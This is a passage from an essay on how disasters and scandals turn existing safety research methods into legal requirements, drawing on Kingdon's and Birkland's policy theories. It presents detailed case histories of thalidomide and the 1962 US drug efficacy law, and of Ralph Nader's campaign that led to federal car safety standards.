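# Disasters and scandals as triggers for turning safety research into regulation

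## How a crisis can turn a research method into a legal requirement

Much safety law requires methods that researchers had developed years earlier and that industry had mostly not adopted. Such laws often followed a disaster or scandal. The US Congress required controlled trials of new drugs in 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, and it required collision-avoidance equipment in airliners after an airliner and a small plane collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986. These cases raise the questions of why existing methods became law only after people were harmed, and whether the harm or the method did more to bring about the law.

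Political scientists have studied the general form of this question since the 1980s, largely through two ideas, the focusing event and the policy window. Neither is specific to safety methods, so both need some adapting.

### Focusing events

John Kingdon, an American political scientist, coined the term "focusing event" in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which drew on interviews with people who worked on US health and transport policy. He observed that problems often need a push before officials attend to them, and that this push can come from a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's own experience. In 1997 Thomas Birkland narrowed the term so that researchers could count such events. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives his definition in full. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, and people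 can reasonably call it harmful or see in it the possibility of future harm. The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable area or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event "virtually simultaneously".

That last condition matters because officials and firms see the figures for a slow harm first and have time to decide how to describe them, while nobody has that head start after a plane crash. Concentration matters too. A crash kills many people at once in one place, while road deaths come in ones and twos, so aviation produces more focusing events than driving does, although flying is statistically safer. Slow harms fall outside the definition even when they are enormous. DeLeo and colleagues found that COVID-19 had a profound effect on the agendas of Congress and the press but still did not qualify as a focusing event. Scandals fit the definition awkwardly, because a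 fraud may have run for years and investigators usually know of it before the public does. A scandal qualifies only if the disclosure was sudden and pointed to a harm.

Birkland's word "potential" is a warning that one can tell how much an event focused attention only by watching what followed. Birkland (2019) concedes in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* that the theory is "entirely retrodictive", and he has generally tracked the two years after an event. The original evidence came from *After Disaster*, in which Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He measured how far each event enlarged the political agenda and set that against the deaths, the damage and the number of people at risk. By his own later account, he paid little attention to what anybody was proposing.

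The outcomes vary widely. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska in 1989 ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 did no visible damage, and the industry argued before Congress that its layers of backup systems had worked. The Columbine school shooting of 1999 set off a national argument about guns, video games, parenting and school budgets, and Congress responded with harsher penalties and money for school security, which it could readily legislate. Birkland now holds that a focusing event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend, but does not create new policy by itself.

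### Three streams and a window

Kingdon tried to explain what else must be present besides a crisis. He started from a 1972 theory of organisations by Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, in which problems and solutions arise separately and people look for problems to fit their solutions as often as the reverse. Kingdon described three "streams". The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to think they should do something about. The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists circulate among themselves. The politics stream consists of who holds office, what interest groups want and what politicians believe the public will accept. A policy window is a short period in which the three streams can be joined. This requires a policy entrepreneur, a person or group that has a proposal ready and presses for it while the window is open.

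Attention can shift to a new problem in a day, but a workable proposal takes years of papers, lunches, hearings and draft bills, a process Kingdon called softening up. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis* that specialists may therefore have to produce a solution before policymakers take any interest in the problem. *The opening of a policy window* (Crossley, 2022) quotes a policy analyst who told Kingdon that advocates of change are "like surfers waiting for the big wave" and will miss it unless they are ready to paddle.

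Cairney and Zahariadis also draw from Kingdon the point that attention to a problem may last only when policymakers know that a solution exists. If so, the event and the method are not independent causes, which makes it harder to weigh one against the other. A ready method may be part of the reason one accident holds attention for two years and another drops out of the news in a fortnight.

On Kingdon's account, if a crisis arrives and nobody has prepared a solution, the policy window opens and then closes with nothing passed. Cairney (2017) argues that once attention has turned to a problem, it is too late to start producing a feasible solution. A Commons Library summary of Kingdon lists the failure of any single alternative to emerge as one reason windows close.

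Birkland's theory allows for a solution that comes after the event. Attention rises whether or not a solution exists, because it follows the size and vividness of the harm, and the event may prompt an inquiry into what went wrong that could eventually produce one. Birkland has since called this hopeful part of his earlier work "at best incomplete". His main example is the response to the attacks of September 11, 2001. The commission that investigated the attacks began work more than a year later and reported in 2004, but Congress had passed the USA Patriot Act within weeks of the attacks. Politicians who favored tougher criminal law and wider intelligence gathering had wanted many if not most of its provisions for years. Aviation security legislation also relied largely on existing ideas. The hijackers had carried simple weapons through checkpoints and got through cockpit doors that did not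 lock, but the debate and the legislation covered a far wider range of measures, most of them long familiar to specialists.

Even when no suitable solution exists, a crisis can lead legislators to pass a law assembled from whatever proposals are ready.

Both theories are loose enough that they need to be applied carefully. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 334 articles that applied Kingdon's framework between 2014 and 2022, and they report the complaint that its users often fail to define or measure its terms. The framework was also first developed to explain how issues reach the agenda. Howlett, McConnell and Perl (2016), in *Moving Policy Theory Forward*, want to extend it to the later stages of policymaking, where much of the process of making a safety method a legal requirement takes place.

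### From invention to enforcement

A test for child car seats might develop in three stages. In the first, invention, an engineer straps a dummy into a seat on a sled, stops the sled abruptly and sees that some seats hold and others tear loose. In the second, validation, other researchers check whether the seats that do well on the sled also protect children in real collisions. In the third, specification, somebody sets the dummy's weight, the sled's speed and the threshold for passing in enough detail that a stranger could run the test.

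The legislature enacts a statute only after this. The statute may do little more than require child seats to meet a safety standard and assign an agency to write it. The agency publishes a draft of the detailed rule, hears from manufacturers, revises the text and perhaps defends it in court. Finally, inspectors enforce the rule by buying seats from shops, running the test and penalising the makers of seats that fail.

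A disaster mainly affects the statute, which legislators under pressure can pass in weeks, as they did in 2001. It may also persuade someone to fund a validation study, but if the study needs five years of collision records, it will still take five years. Rule-making is slow as well, and it happens after most reporters have moved on. Birkland notes that delay is a strategy for opponents of a change, because it shifts the debate from alarm to the actual costs. Legislators can keep some of the early pressure on the agency by setting a deadline in the statute.

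Haste can also lead a legislature to require a test that nobody has validated. Then either the law locks in a poor test or the agency has to do the research under a deadline. A statute may also contain no method at all. DeLeo and colleagues caution that a new law after a disaster doesn't prove that anyone learned from it, since many such laws just send more money to existing institutions. A more familiar worry is that the window for action may close before a solution has enough evidence behind it, and Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) adds that even a sound policy can fail in implementation.

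The claim that a disaster led to a rule may therefore be true of the statute but false of the rule that inspectors eventually apply, which may rest on twenty years of earlier laboratory work and ten years of later negotiation.

### What makes a method ready

"Ready" needs a fixed meaning, or it will come to mean "adopted". A reasonable working test is that, before the event, the method had:

1. a written procedure that people other than its inventor could follow;
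2. evidence that it measures the harm in question, or prevents it;
3. results that others could reproduce;
4. enough people and equipment to apply it across the industry;
5. a cost that the industry and its customers could bear.

The closest match in the literature to the working test of readiness is Kingdon's list of what lets a proposal survive among specialists. In *From policy theory to application*, Herweg, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis count the policy stream as ready once at least one proposal is technically feasible, acceptable to the values of the policy community, tolerable in cost and likely to be received well by decision-makers. The working test keeps feasibility and cost, and defines feasibility in more detail. It deliberately drops the other two criteria because, if a method counted as ready only when politicians were receptive to it, nearly every method that became law would be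 ready by definition, and nobody could test whether readiness had helped.

Cost is the hardest of the five to judge, because a disaster changes what costs people will accept. A device that airlines called ruinously expensive may look cheap after a collision, even at the same price. A fair comparison therefore uses estimates and objections from before the disaster. Evidence of readiness for the other four should also predate it, and should be things like published procedures, field trials and working equipment.

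A method may also be only partly ready. It might have a clear procedure and good evidence behind it, but only one laboratory in the country may be able to carry it out. A statute would then probably pass quickly, followed by a long wait while laboratories hire and train staff. If the evidence is missing instead, the argument over whether the method works will probably start after the law has passed.

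### Questions to put to each case

Useful evidence on whether a requirement would have come without the event includes a bill already in committee, an agency's draft rule, or another country that acted without a disaster of its own. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, whose work Birkland cites, found that civilian nuclear power in the United States was for practical purposes dead by 1974, five years before the Three Mile Island accident that many people believe killed the industry. Sometimes the event will have changed only the date of a requirement, which can still matter a lot if people were dying in the meantime.

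To judge whether an event would have produced the requirement without a ready method, we can compare it with a similar event that happened before the method was ready. If no requirement followed the earlier event, the method looks decisive, but the later event may have led to a requirement simply because it was the second. Kingdon thought that a single accident can pass for a fluke while two close together look like a trend. He noticed that his transport interviewees mentioned air accidents only in 1979, after a mid-air collision at San Diego in late 1978 and the crash of a DC-10 at Chicago the following year. Research that DeLeo and colleagues review likewise suggests that windows for policy change tend to open after accumulated experience rather than one-off events. To tell the two explanations apart, one has to look at what officials said they lacked after the first event.

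A method that becomes required after a disaster would not necessarily have prevented it, though people often assume so. Locked cockpit doors would at least have hindered the September 11 hijackers, but better bomb detectors, which advocates also used the attacks to argue for, would have done nothing to stop them. A requirement of the second kind may still be a good one, but the event that prompted it is not evidence for it, so the evidence has to come from somewhere else.

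### The crises that changed nothing

The choice of cases may bias the answers to all three questions, because people tend to remember the disasters that were followed by change. Cairney and Zahariadis say that most windows for major change close before anyone uses them. Those episodes produce no statute, and historians rarely study them.

Studying only the disasters that led to reform can be badly misleading. Suppose that a method was ready beforehand in 80 of 100 disasters, and that one disaster in ten led to a requirement whether or not a method was ready. That gives eight reforms with a ready method and two without. A historian who studied only these ten reforms would find a ready method behind 80 per cent of them and might well conclude that preparation made reform more likely, though in this example it made no difference. The historian could correct the mistake by also studying the 90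 disasters that led to no requirement.

Herweg and colleagues urge researchers to look for policy windows that opened and produced no change, partly to answer the charge that Kingdon's framework is a "deus ex machina" for explaining outcomes after the fact. Comparative studies of crises and regulation do some of this. The gap in evidence about such cases also weakens any forecast that the next shock will lead to regulation, including some people's hope that regulation will follow an AI "warning shot", an incident that reveals a much larger danger without itself being a catastrophe.

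Some safety requirements come about without a disaster, through routine revisions of technical standards or an agency's ordinary work. They make poor stories, and a collection of famous reforms will leave them out too, so disasters look more necessary than they are.

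## Thalidomide and the controlled drug trial

Thalidomide was a sleeping pill that the West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling in October 1957. Companies later sold it in more than 40 other countries, and because it also eased nausea, many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. Taken early in pregnancy, it could stop a child's arms and legs from developing, so that the hands grew straight from the shoulders or the feet from the hips. The drug was not on sale in the United States at the time, but within a year of the discovery that it caused these defects, Congress had rewritten American drug law. The biggest change required manufacturers to prove that a drug works, although the problem with thalidomide had been its safety.

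### A law that approved drugs by default

The American law at the time dated from 1938, when Congress responded to a poisonous medicine that had killed more than 100 people. Before selling a new drug, a company had to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that it was safe. Junod points out in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* that the Act named no particular tests and did not really require approval. If the agency raised no objection within 60 days, which it could extend to 180, the company was free to sell. Companies did not have to show that a drug worked, although FDA reviewers sometimes kept a useless cancer or diabetes remedy off the market by calling it unsafe.

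The evidence companies submitted was often weak. William Goodrich, the FDA's chief lawyer, recalled that a company doctor would give samples to local physicians, who would write back something like "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine."

In December 1959, Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, opened hearings on why prescription drugs sold for so much more than they cost to make. The companies answered that research was expensive, which led the senators to ask what the research consisted of. A former medical director of Squibb agreed that most research fails, but said the trouble was that "they market so many of their failures."

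Kefauver introduced a bill in 1961. FDA historian John Swann recounts in the agency's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* that the industry, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed it, and that the Kennedy White House did not support it at first. FDA officials did not expect it to pass. Winton Rankin, who worked on legislation for the agency's commissioner, says in the National Library of Medicine's oral history *Winton Rankin* (1974) that the attitude was to humor the senator until he went away. He also admits that the agency had not known the extent of the abuses the hearings exposed.

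Others in Washington besides Kefauver wanted proof of efficacy. Theodore Ellenbogen drafted food and drug bills for the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, the FDA's parent department. In the National Library of Medicine's *Theodore Ellenbogen* (1974), he recalls that the department was working on its own proposals long before Kefauver had a bill, and that Kefauver took up the efficacy requirement after witnesses had raised it at his hearings. Ellenbogen was speaking twelve years later and defending his own side's claim to the idea, but if he is even roughly right, the requirement had two sets of sponsors before anyone in Washington had heard of the birth defects. Neither was close to success. Healy writes in *The Tragedy of Lou Lasagna* (2013) that by early 1962 Kefauver's opponents had gutted his bill and his hearings had stopped.

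### Kelsey's second file

Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist, joined the FDA as a medical reviewer in August 1960. Thalidomide was about the second application she received. She explains in *Autobiographical Reflections* that she was given it because she was the newest reviewer and her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be easy.

The William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell the drug as Kevadon. A chemist, a pharmacologist and Kelsey each found faults in the application. The pharmacologist noticed that animals absorbed very little of the drug, so the huge doses they had survived were weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. *The History of Thalidomide* reports that nobody had measured how much reached the blood in the original German animal studies. Kelsey objected to the clinical section, which consisted of about thirty doctors' reports, many of them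 closer to testimonials than to studies. Shortly before the 60 days ran out, she told Merrell that the application was incomplete, which stopped the countdown. Merrell sent more material, which she also found incomplete.

Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed peripheral neuritis, a painful tingling in the arms and feet, after taking thalidomide for some time. She asked Merrell for more proof of safety and began to ask about pregnancy. If a few months on the drug could damage an adult's nerves, it might well harm a fetus exposed for up to nine. Merrell had studied its use only in late pregnancy. Kelsey says she objected because there was no evidence that the drug was safe, and that she was not thinking of missing limbs.

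In *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Hooper and Henderson (2024) tell a less flattering story, which they attribute to a former colleague of Kelsey's. In this version, Kelsey had mislaid some of Merrell's papers and kept asking for more information partly to avoid admitting it. The story is second-hand and does not account for the faults that the chemist and the pharmacologist found.

Doctors abroad found the birth defects. Widukind Lenz, a German pediatrician, sent questionnaires to the parents of malformed babies, and about a fifth of the mothers reported taking thalidomide. When he asked all the parents about thalidomide by name, the figure rose to half. William McBride, an obstetrician in Australia, independently linked the drug to birth defects. Grünenthal withdrew the drug in November 1961, and Merrell withdrew its application the following March.

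The FDA had assumed that a few dozen American doctors had supplies of thalidomide. In April 1962 it asked Merrell for a complete list and received more than 1,000 names. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* puts the totals at over 2.5 million tablets, over 1,200 doctors and about 20,000 patients, at least 207 of them pregnant. Swann puts the number of pregnant women at over 600. Merrell had told many of the doctors that approval was near and that they need not bother much about records. Many patients did not know the drug was experimental.

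The FDA found 17 affected births in the United States and traced about ten of them to Merrell's tablets and the rest to tablets from overseas. Worldwide estimates range from 8,000 to more than 10,000, not counting stillbirths. *Thalidomide and cancer* (McBride, 2002) reports that about 40 per cent of the affected babies in Germany died soon after birth.

### The leak of July 1962

This was all public by the spring of 1962. Helen Taussig, a heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore, had toured Germany to examine the children and had described them to a House committee that was considering drug legislation. Only a couple of newspaper reports followed. So Kefauver's staff gave the *Washington Post* a different story, about how Kelsey, an FDA doctor, had stood up to a drug company and saved the country from disaster. The *Post* ran it on the front page on 15 July. By early August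 President Kennedy had warned Americans to check their medicine cabinets and had given Kelsey a medal.

Kelsey writes that five or six years of fighting over the drug laws "suddenly melted away." According to the FDA, both houses passed the bill unanimously on 2 October 1962, and Kennedy signed it on 10 October. It became known as the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, after its sponsors in the Senate and House. *Orphans in the Market* records that the bill had lost most of the provisions meant to increase price competition, which had been Kefauver's original aim.

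Thalidomide fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event awkwardly, because FDA officials had known about the birth defects for more than seven months before most Americans heard of them. Kefauver's staff, who already had a bill and needed an event to advance it, were partly responsible for the sudden public discovery. Richard McFadyen, the historian who conducted the National Library of Medicine interviews, thought there would probably have been no law at all without thalidomide. The state of the bill that spring supports him, at least for 1962. But Ellenbogen's unfinished proposals give some reason to think an efficacy requirement would have come back in a later Congress.

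### What researchers already knew how to do

A controlled trial compares patients who get a treatment with similar patients who do not. The model for later work came from Britain just after the Second World War, when the statistician Austin Bradford Hill had to test the antibiotic streptomycin against tuberculosis and could not get enough of it for everybody. The shortage justified assigning patients at random to the drug or to a comparison group. Random assignment kept doctors from choosing who got the drug, which matters because they tend to give a new drug to their healthier patients. The patients and doctors knew who was getting streptomycin, because Hill's group did not want to give anyone dummy injections, but the results, published in 1948, were still convincing.

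Hill and North American colleagues such as Harry Gold at Cornell then worked out general criteria for trials: formal rules for selecting patients, random assignment, double blinding (neither patient nor researcher knows who is getting which treatment), fixed doses, and observations at set intervals. Some FDA scientists had published an outline of proper trial methods in 1944, with a disclaimer that it was not a regulation.

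Louis Lasagna did more than anyone to promote the controlled trial in American medicine. He had studied the placebo response at Harvard, and in 1954 he moved to Johns Hopkins to set up a department of clinical pharmacology, the study of how drugs act in patients. *The Controlled Clinical Trial* (Lasagna, 1955) explained the method's theory and practice to doctors who faced what he called a constant bombardment of claims about drugs. The next year he argued in print that federal law should require evidence that drugs were effective as well as safe. At Kefauver's hearings he testified that adequately controlled comparisons of drugs were "almost impossible to find."

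That testimony was an argument for the law, but it also gave reason to worry about how well the law could be carried out. In 1951 an expert had estimated that 45 per cent of clinical trials had no control group. A few academics knew how to run a good trial, but most of the people who would have to do so under the new law had never run one.

### "Adequate and well-controlled"

The 1962 law required "substantial evidence" that a drug will have the effect its label claims. It defined this as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations," by experts qualified to evaluate the drug, from which such experts could fairly and responsibly conclude that it works (Nightingale, 1981, *Drug Regulation and Policy Formulation*).

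"Substantial evidence" is a low standard in American law. A former FDA chief counsel placed it somewhere between a scintilla and a preponderance, and a new drug did not have to be better than those already on sale. But the drug law's definition of the term excludes whole kinds of evidence. A company without a controlled investigation could not meet the standard with letters from satisfied doctors, however many it had.

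According to Healy, the FDA wanted the law to demand a preponderance of the evidence, while the industry wanted the softer word "substantial." John Blair, Kefauver's chief economist, proposed a compromise in which the law would use "substantial" but define it by the kind of study. Healy says the wording came from Lasagna. Junod also describes a last-minute compromise over study methods, but does not mention Lasagna as its author. She cites a 1964 history by Richard Harris, which says that the industry did not understand what it had agreed to, while the health department's lawyer saw at once how much power the word "adequate" would give the government. Lasagna's authorship is plausible, since he was advising Kefauver's staff and had been using this vocabulary for years, but the claim rests on Healy's account.

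The statute did not define "adequate" or "well-controlled." Witnesses had made clear to Congress that such a study needed at least a control group, random allocation and some protection against bias, such as standard criteria for judging the result. Congress left any further requirements to the FDA.

### A safety disaster and an efficacy law

Thalidomide was effective as a sedative and a treatment for nausea. Hooper and Henderson emphasize that a drug that was effective but unsafe led to a law about effectiveness, although the FDA had been able to refuse unsafe drugs since 1938. They add that even testing under the new rules might have missed the danger, and quote two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who think that laboratories at the time did not commonly use the strain of rodent that would have revealed the defects. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical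 research enterprise* likewise notes that thalidomide does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the usual test animals.

Kefauver and the health department wanted the law's efficacy requirement to stop the sale of drugs that did nothing, not to prevent another thalidomide disaster. It passed because it was already in the bill when the bill began to advance through Congress. Some other parts of the law did respond to the events of 1962. A company now had to notify the FDA and submit animal results before giving a new drug to people. Researchers had to supervise their studies personally and could not pass the drug on. Senator Jacob Javits of New York added a requirement that patients consent to taking an experimental drug. New drugs were no longer approved by default after 60 days, and the FDA had to approve each one. In about ten of the 17 affected births in the United States, the thalidomide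 came from tablets that Merrell had distributed among doctors who kept poor records. These provisions would have made such distribution much harder.

The idea of safety also links thalidomide to the efficacy requirement, though more loosely. No drug is free of risk, so calling one safe means that its benefits outweigh its harms, and judging that requires measuring the benefits. Robert Temple, who joined the FDA in 1972 and later directed its Office of Medical Policy, told Linda Bren, writing for the agency, that before 1962 the FDA had little good evidence of benefit to weigh against risk. This is a sound reason for an efficacy requirement, but it would have been just as sound without thalidomide.

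### The trial that Lasagna had already run

According to Healy, thalidomide was the only drug that had gone through a placebo-controlled trial before reaching the market, and that trial, run by Lasagna, had shown it to be effective and safe. Lasagna did run such a trial, reported in *Thalidomide* (Lasagna, 1960), on medical and surgical patients at Johns Hopkins Hospital. The National Institutes of Health and Merrell funded it, and Merrell also supplied the drug. At bedtime, the patients were randomly given a placebo, 100 milligrams of thalidomide or 200 milligrams. The next morning an interviewer asked how long they had taken to fall asleep, how long they had slept and how they felt.

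| | Placebo | 100 mg | 200 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 41 | 25 | 25 |
| Average time to fall asleep (minutes) | 58 | 59 | 23 |
| Average sleep (hours) | 6.1 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Patients reporting side effects | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The lower dose did no better than the placebo, and the higher dose did clearly better than both. The trial was good for its time. Healy's word "safe" goes too far, since Lasagna wrote that doctors would need wider experience to define the drug's safety margin. Calling this a test before marketing is also odd, because West Germans had been buying the drug for two years when Lasagna submitted the paper.

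The trial lasted one night for each patient, and the interviewers asked only about that night. Thalidomide's worst harm was to children whose mothers had taken it in early pregnancy, and it appeared months later. A larger trial would not have helped much. Merrell's distribution led to about ten known affected births among roughly 20,000 patients, or one in 2,000, so a sleep trial of 1,000 ordinary patients would more likely than not have included no such birth, even if somebody had followed every patient for a year. A second controlled comparison, *Control Study of Thalidomide (Kevadon), a New Hypnotic Agent*, was published in December 1961, the month after Grünenthal stopped selling thalidomide. It reported that the drug was at least as good as phenobarbital for short-term use and might become a valuable hypnotic.

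Lasagna himself did not see the danger. Gaw (2013), in *Saving Marilyn*, reports that on 7 September 1961 Lasagna, as Merrell's paid expert, went with two company officials to Kelsey's office to argue for approval. Kelsey remembers a Merrell conference early that month at which the visitors stopped criticizing the FDA when somebody asked whether the drug was safe in pregnancy, because there were no data to answer the question. She had asked the company for case histories of women who had taken it throughout pregnancy. Even such a crude study could have found the defects.

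### Eight years to a definition

For the first few years after 1962, companies had little guidance on what the FDA would accept. Agency staff feared that helping to design a trial would compromise their neutrality in judging its results, so companies often learned what was wrong with their studies from the rejection letter.

The law also required the FDA to review every drug it had cleared for safety alone between 1938 and 1962, more than 3,000 in all. In 1966 the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences to do the work, and thirty panels of experts rated each claim for each drug on a scale from effective to ineffective. The FDA then had to remove the drugs that failed from the market, and manufacturers went to court. Judges blocked its first attempts, which were against a group of drugs called bioflavonoids and against Panalba, a combination of two antibiotics that brought in 12 per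 cent of Upjohn's income in 1969.

If the agency had to hold a full hearing for every drug, the job would take decades. Herbert Ley, who ran its medical bureau and then the agency itself, instead supported defining an adequate and well-controlled study by regulation and refusing a hearing to any company that could not offer such a study. Junod credits the first draft of the regulation to William Beaver, a clinical pharmacologist at Georgetown University. The rule allowed comparison with a placebo, no treatment, another drug, or past records of the disease. It stated that "uncontrolled studies are not acceptable evidence." A company that did not submit positive results from at least two clinical studies would lose its approval without a hearing.

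The FDA issued the rule in September 1969. The drug manufacturers' association sued, and a federal court in Delaware blocked the rule because the agency had not asked for public comment first. The FDA took comments and reissued the rule in May 1970, and the same court upheld it. A federal appeals court also allowed the withdrawal of Panalba that year. By the end of 1971 the agency had dealt with dozens of hearing requests and granted none. In 1973 the Supreme Court, in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning*, agreed that the FDA could refuse a hearing to a company with no evidence of the required kind, although it thought Hynson had offered enough to deserve one.

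Lasagna sided with Upjohn in the dispute over Panalba, arguing that the drug's wide use suggested it worked. The FDA's lawyer pointed out to him that he had spent the 1950s attacking that kind of evidence.

The review lasted more than 20 years and removed over 1,100 products. Some of them may have worked, and Healy objects that effective older drugs disappeared because their makers chose not to pay for new trials. But Temple called most of the old studies "inadequate beyond belief". They often had no written plan and almost never had a plan for the statistics.

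New trials were not much better at first. In 1962, Temple said, most people did not know how to do a controlled trial. He described a company that tested a painkiller, found no effect, and then divided the patients by how much pain they had been in. The drug seemed to help those with moderate or severe pain. When the company did the same in a second study, the drug seemed to help only those with mild pain. Anyone who divides the patients in enough ways will find a group in which the drug appears to work, so the FDA came to require researchers to say in advance how they would judge success.

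Even a trial that looked exemplary could be flawed. In 1980 a study of about 1,600 heart attack survivors appeared to show that the drug Anturane prevented sudden death. Its published reports had left out nine patients who died, eight of whom had been taking Anturane. When FDA reviewers added excluded patients back into the analysis, the effect disappeared. After that the agency required companies to account for every participant.

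Judged by the working test of readiness, the controlled trial in 1962 had a written procedure, good evidence behind it and results that others had reproduced, but too few people trained to use it. When Kelsey arrived, the FDA had twelve or thirteen doctors reviewing new drugs, several of them half-time, and few companies had anyone better trained. Congress could make the method compulsory within months because Hill, Gold and Lasagna had already invented it, but training drug companies and the FDA to use it properly took until well into the 1980s.

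### Britain and West Germany

Both countries had sold the drug for more than three years, had far more victims than the United States, and took longer to pass comparable laws. Britain set up a Committee on Safety of Drugs in 1963. From the start of 1964 it reviewed new drugs under a voluntary agreement with the industry, and that year it introduced the Yellow Card, a form on which doctors report suspected side effects. The James Lind Library's *Thalidomide an unanticipated adverse effect* counts reporting systems of this kind among the main changes that followed the disaster. They addressed the thalidomide problem more directly than efficacy trials did, since alert doctors had noticed the defects. Parliament passed the Medicines Act in 1968, and compulsory licensing began in 1971, with efficacy as one of the criteria.

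West Germany had passed its first national drug law in 1961, a few months before Lenz's warning. The law required companies to register a new drug but not to prove that it worked. An amendment in 1964 tightened the rules on testing. A general requirement to prove efficacy was not passed until 1976 and took effect in 1978, about sixteen years after the American requirement.

The amount of harm does not explain which country legislated first. Nor does access to the controlled trial method, at least for Britain, where Hill had run the streptomycin trial. Unlike the other two countries, the United States had an agency that had been able to hold back new drugs since 1938, so Congress was adding a test to an existing procedure. It also had a bill that Kefauver's staff had spent years preparing. Three countries are too few to settle the question, and the British habit of working through agreements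 with industry may account for part of the delay there. Still, the comparison suggests that having a bill ready can speed up legislation as much as having a research method ready.

### Did the efficacy rule keep useful drugs away?

Critics soon complained that the amendments slowed the arrival of new drugs. Tantibanchachai reports that the FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drug substances a year before the amendments and 15.7 a year in the decade after. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that approvals were 61 per cent lower than they would have been without the law. Lasagna joined the critics. In *Regulation and Drug Development*, he and Wardell compared the arrival of new drugs in Britain and the United States and argued that a "drug lag" harmed American patients.

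Hooper and Henderson build on Peltzman's work. They estimate that developing one approved drug cost $179 million in the 1970s and $2.56 billion by the 2000s and early 2010s, in 2013 dollars, and they attribute most of the time and expense to efficacy trials. They argue that the trials are not worth it, because doctors and patients find out whether a drug works by trying it. They note that more than one in five American outpatient prescriptions is for a use the FDA has never approved.

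A law meant to stop the sale of drugs that don't work would be expected to reduce approvals, but Peltzman concluded that this one acted more like an arbitrary quota, cutting good and bad drugs alike. His finding is serious, but it depends on a projection from the years before 1962, and thalidomide had frightened companies and regulators whatever Congress did. That fear can less easily explain the difference from Britain, which had been through the same scare and worse. Costs kept rising by about 7.5 per cent a year for decades after the law passed, so the 1962 requirement cannot account for all of the increase. According to *Need for NAMs*, some researchers argue that strict rules also make companies choose their candidates more carefully, which raises the share that succeed.

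The claim that doctors can judge a drug by trying it on patients is the weakest part of the case. Many patients get better anyway, and without a comparison group their doctors will credit the drug. Doctors had been trying drugs this way for decades, yet when the expert panels reviewed the evidence, they found that many products were not effective for any of their claimed uses.

A government review panel under the law professor Norman Dorsen spent two years on these questions and reported in 1977. Nightingale writes that the panel found the system of approving drugs on evidence of safety and effectiveness "fundamentally sound," but found that the FDA's management of it needed substantial improvement. Delay was a real problem, but the panel thought the FDA could reduce it without giving up proof that drugs work.

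## Ralph Nader's campaign and federal car safety standards

Four years after it rewrote the drug law, Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act with no votes against it. The Act, which President Lyndon Johnson signed on 9 September 1966, required the federal government to set safety standards for new cars. About 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads, but no particular crash led to the Act. In the spring of 1966, the news that General Motors (GM) had hired private detectives to investigate a young lawyer, Ralph Nader, caught the country's attention.

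### Deaths that came one at a time

Harry Truman told a safety conference in 1947 that if the 33,500 people killed in traffic the year before had all died at once in one community, "the whole world would have been profoundly shocked." Weingroff recounts in *President Dwight D Eisenhower and the Federal Role in Highway Safety* (2003) that the federal government spent much of the next fifteen years on conferences, committees and slogans. Annual deaths passed 40,000 in 1962 and reached 47,700 in 1964, and by then deaths per mile driven were rising too.

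Safety officials followed the "three E's": enforcement, education and engineering. Nader complained that they applied enforcement and education to the driver and engineering to the road, which left out the car. In 1961 GM's president, John Gordon, called the idea of designing cars to make collisions harmless "a perplexing combination of defeatism and wishful thinking."

Congress had begun to act before Nader's book appeared. Kenneth Roberts, an Alabama congressman, opened hearings on car safety in 1956, and in 1964 he won a law that required safety devices on cars the federal government bought. The General Services Administration (GSA), which does the government's buying, published a list of 17 features in June 1965, including padded dashboards, seat belt anchorages and impact-absorbing steering columns. In March 1965, Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut began a year of hearings on the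 federal role in traffic safety.

### The book and the detectives

Nader had been writing about dangerous car design since 1959. In 1964 Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an assistant secretary of labor who had also blamed the industry for road deaths, hired him as a part-time consultant. Nader wrote the Labor Department a long report that attracted no attention. In his book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published on 30 November 1965, he argued that manufacturers could build safer cars but put styling first. He attacked the Chevrolet Corvair in the opening chapter, writing that the rear-engined compact's back end could break away in a turn and roll the car over.

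*How Ralph Nader Changed Car Safety in America* (Daugherty, 2026) reports that Nader's book sold modestly until GM's investigation of him became public. The detectives had found nothing useful. Nader told journalists that someone was following him, and the *New York Times* reported harassing telephone calls and attempts by women to lure him into compromising situations. GM admitted to an investigation but called it routine, denied harassing him, and said it had wanted to know whether he represented people suing over the Corvair. In March 1966 Ribicoff summoned GM's president, James Roche, who apologized, and that evening Nader was on all the network news programs. He sued for invasion of privacy, and in 1970 GM settled for $425,000 without admitting guilt. *Unsafe At Any Speed* (2025), published by the Center for Study of Responsive Law, which Nader founded, states that he used the money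 to start several public interest groups.

Road deaths were too common and too scattered to count as a focusing event in Birkland's sense. The exposure of GM's surveillance of Nader was sudden and rare, and most of Congress learned of it when the public did. But it revealed a harm to Nader's privacy and provided no information about how to design a safer steering column. Kingdon's looser account, in which a symbol that catches on can have the same effect as a disaster, fits better. The industry had been asking the public to trust its judgment about safety, and the scandal made it harder for people to do so.

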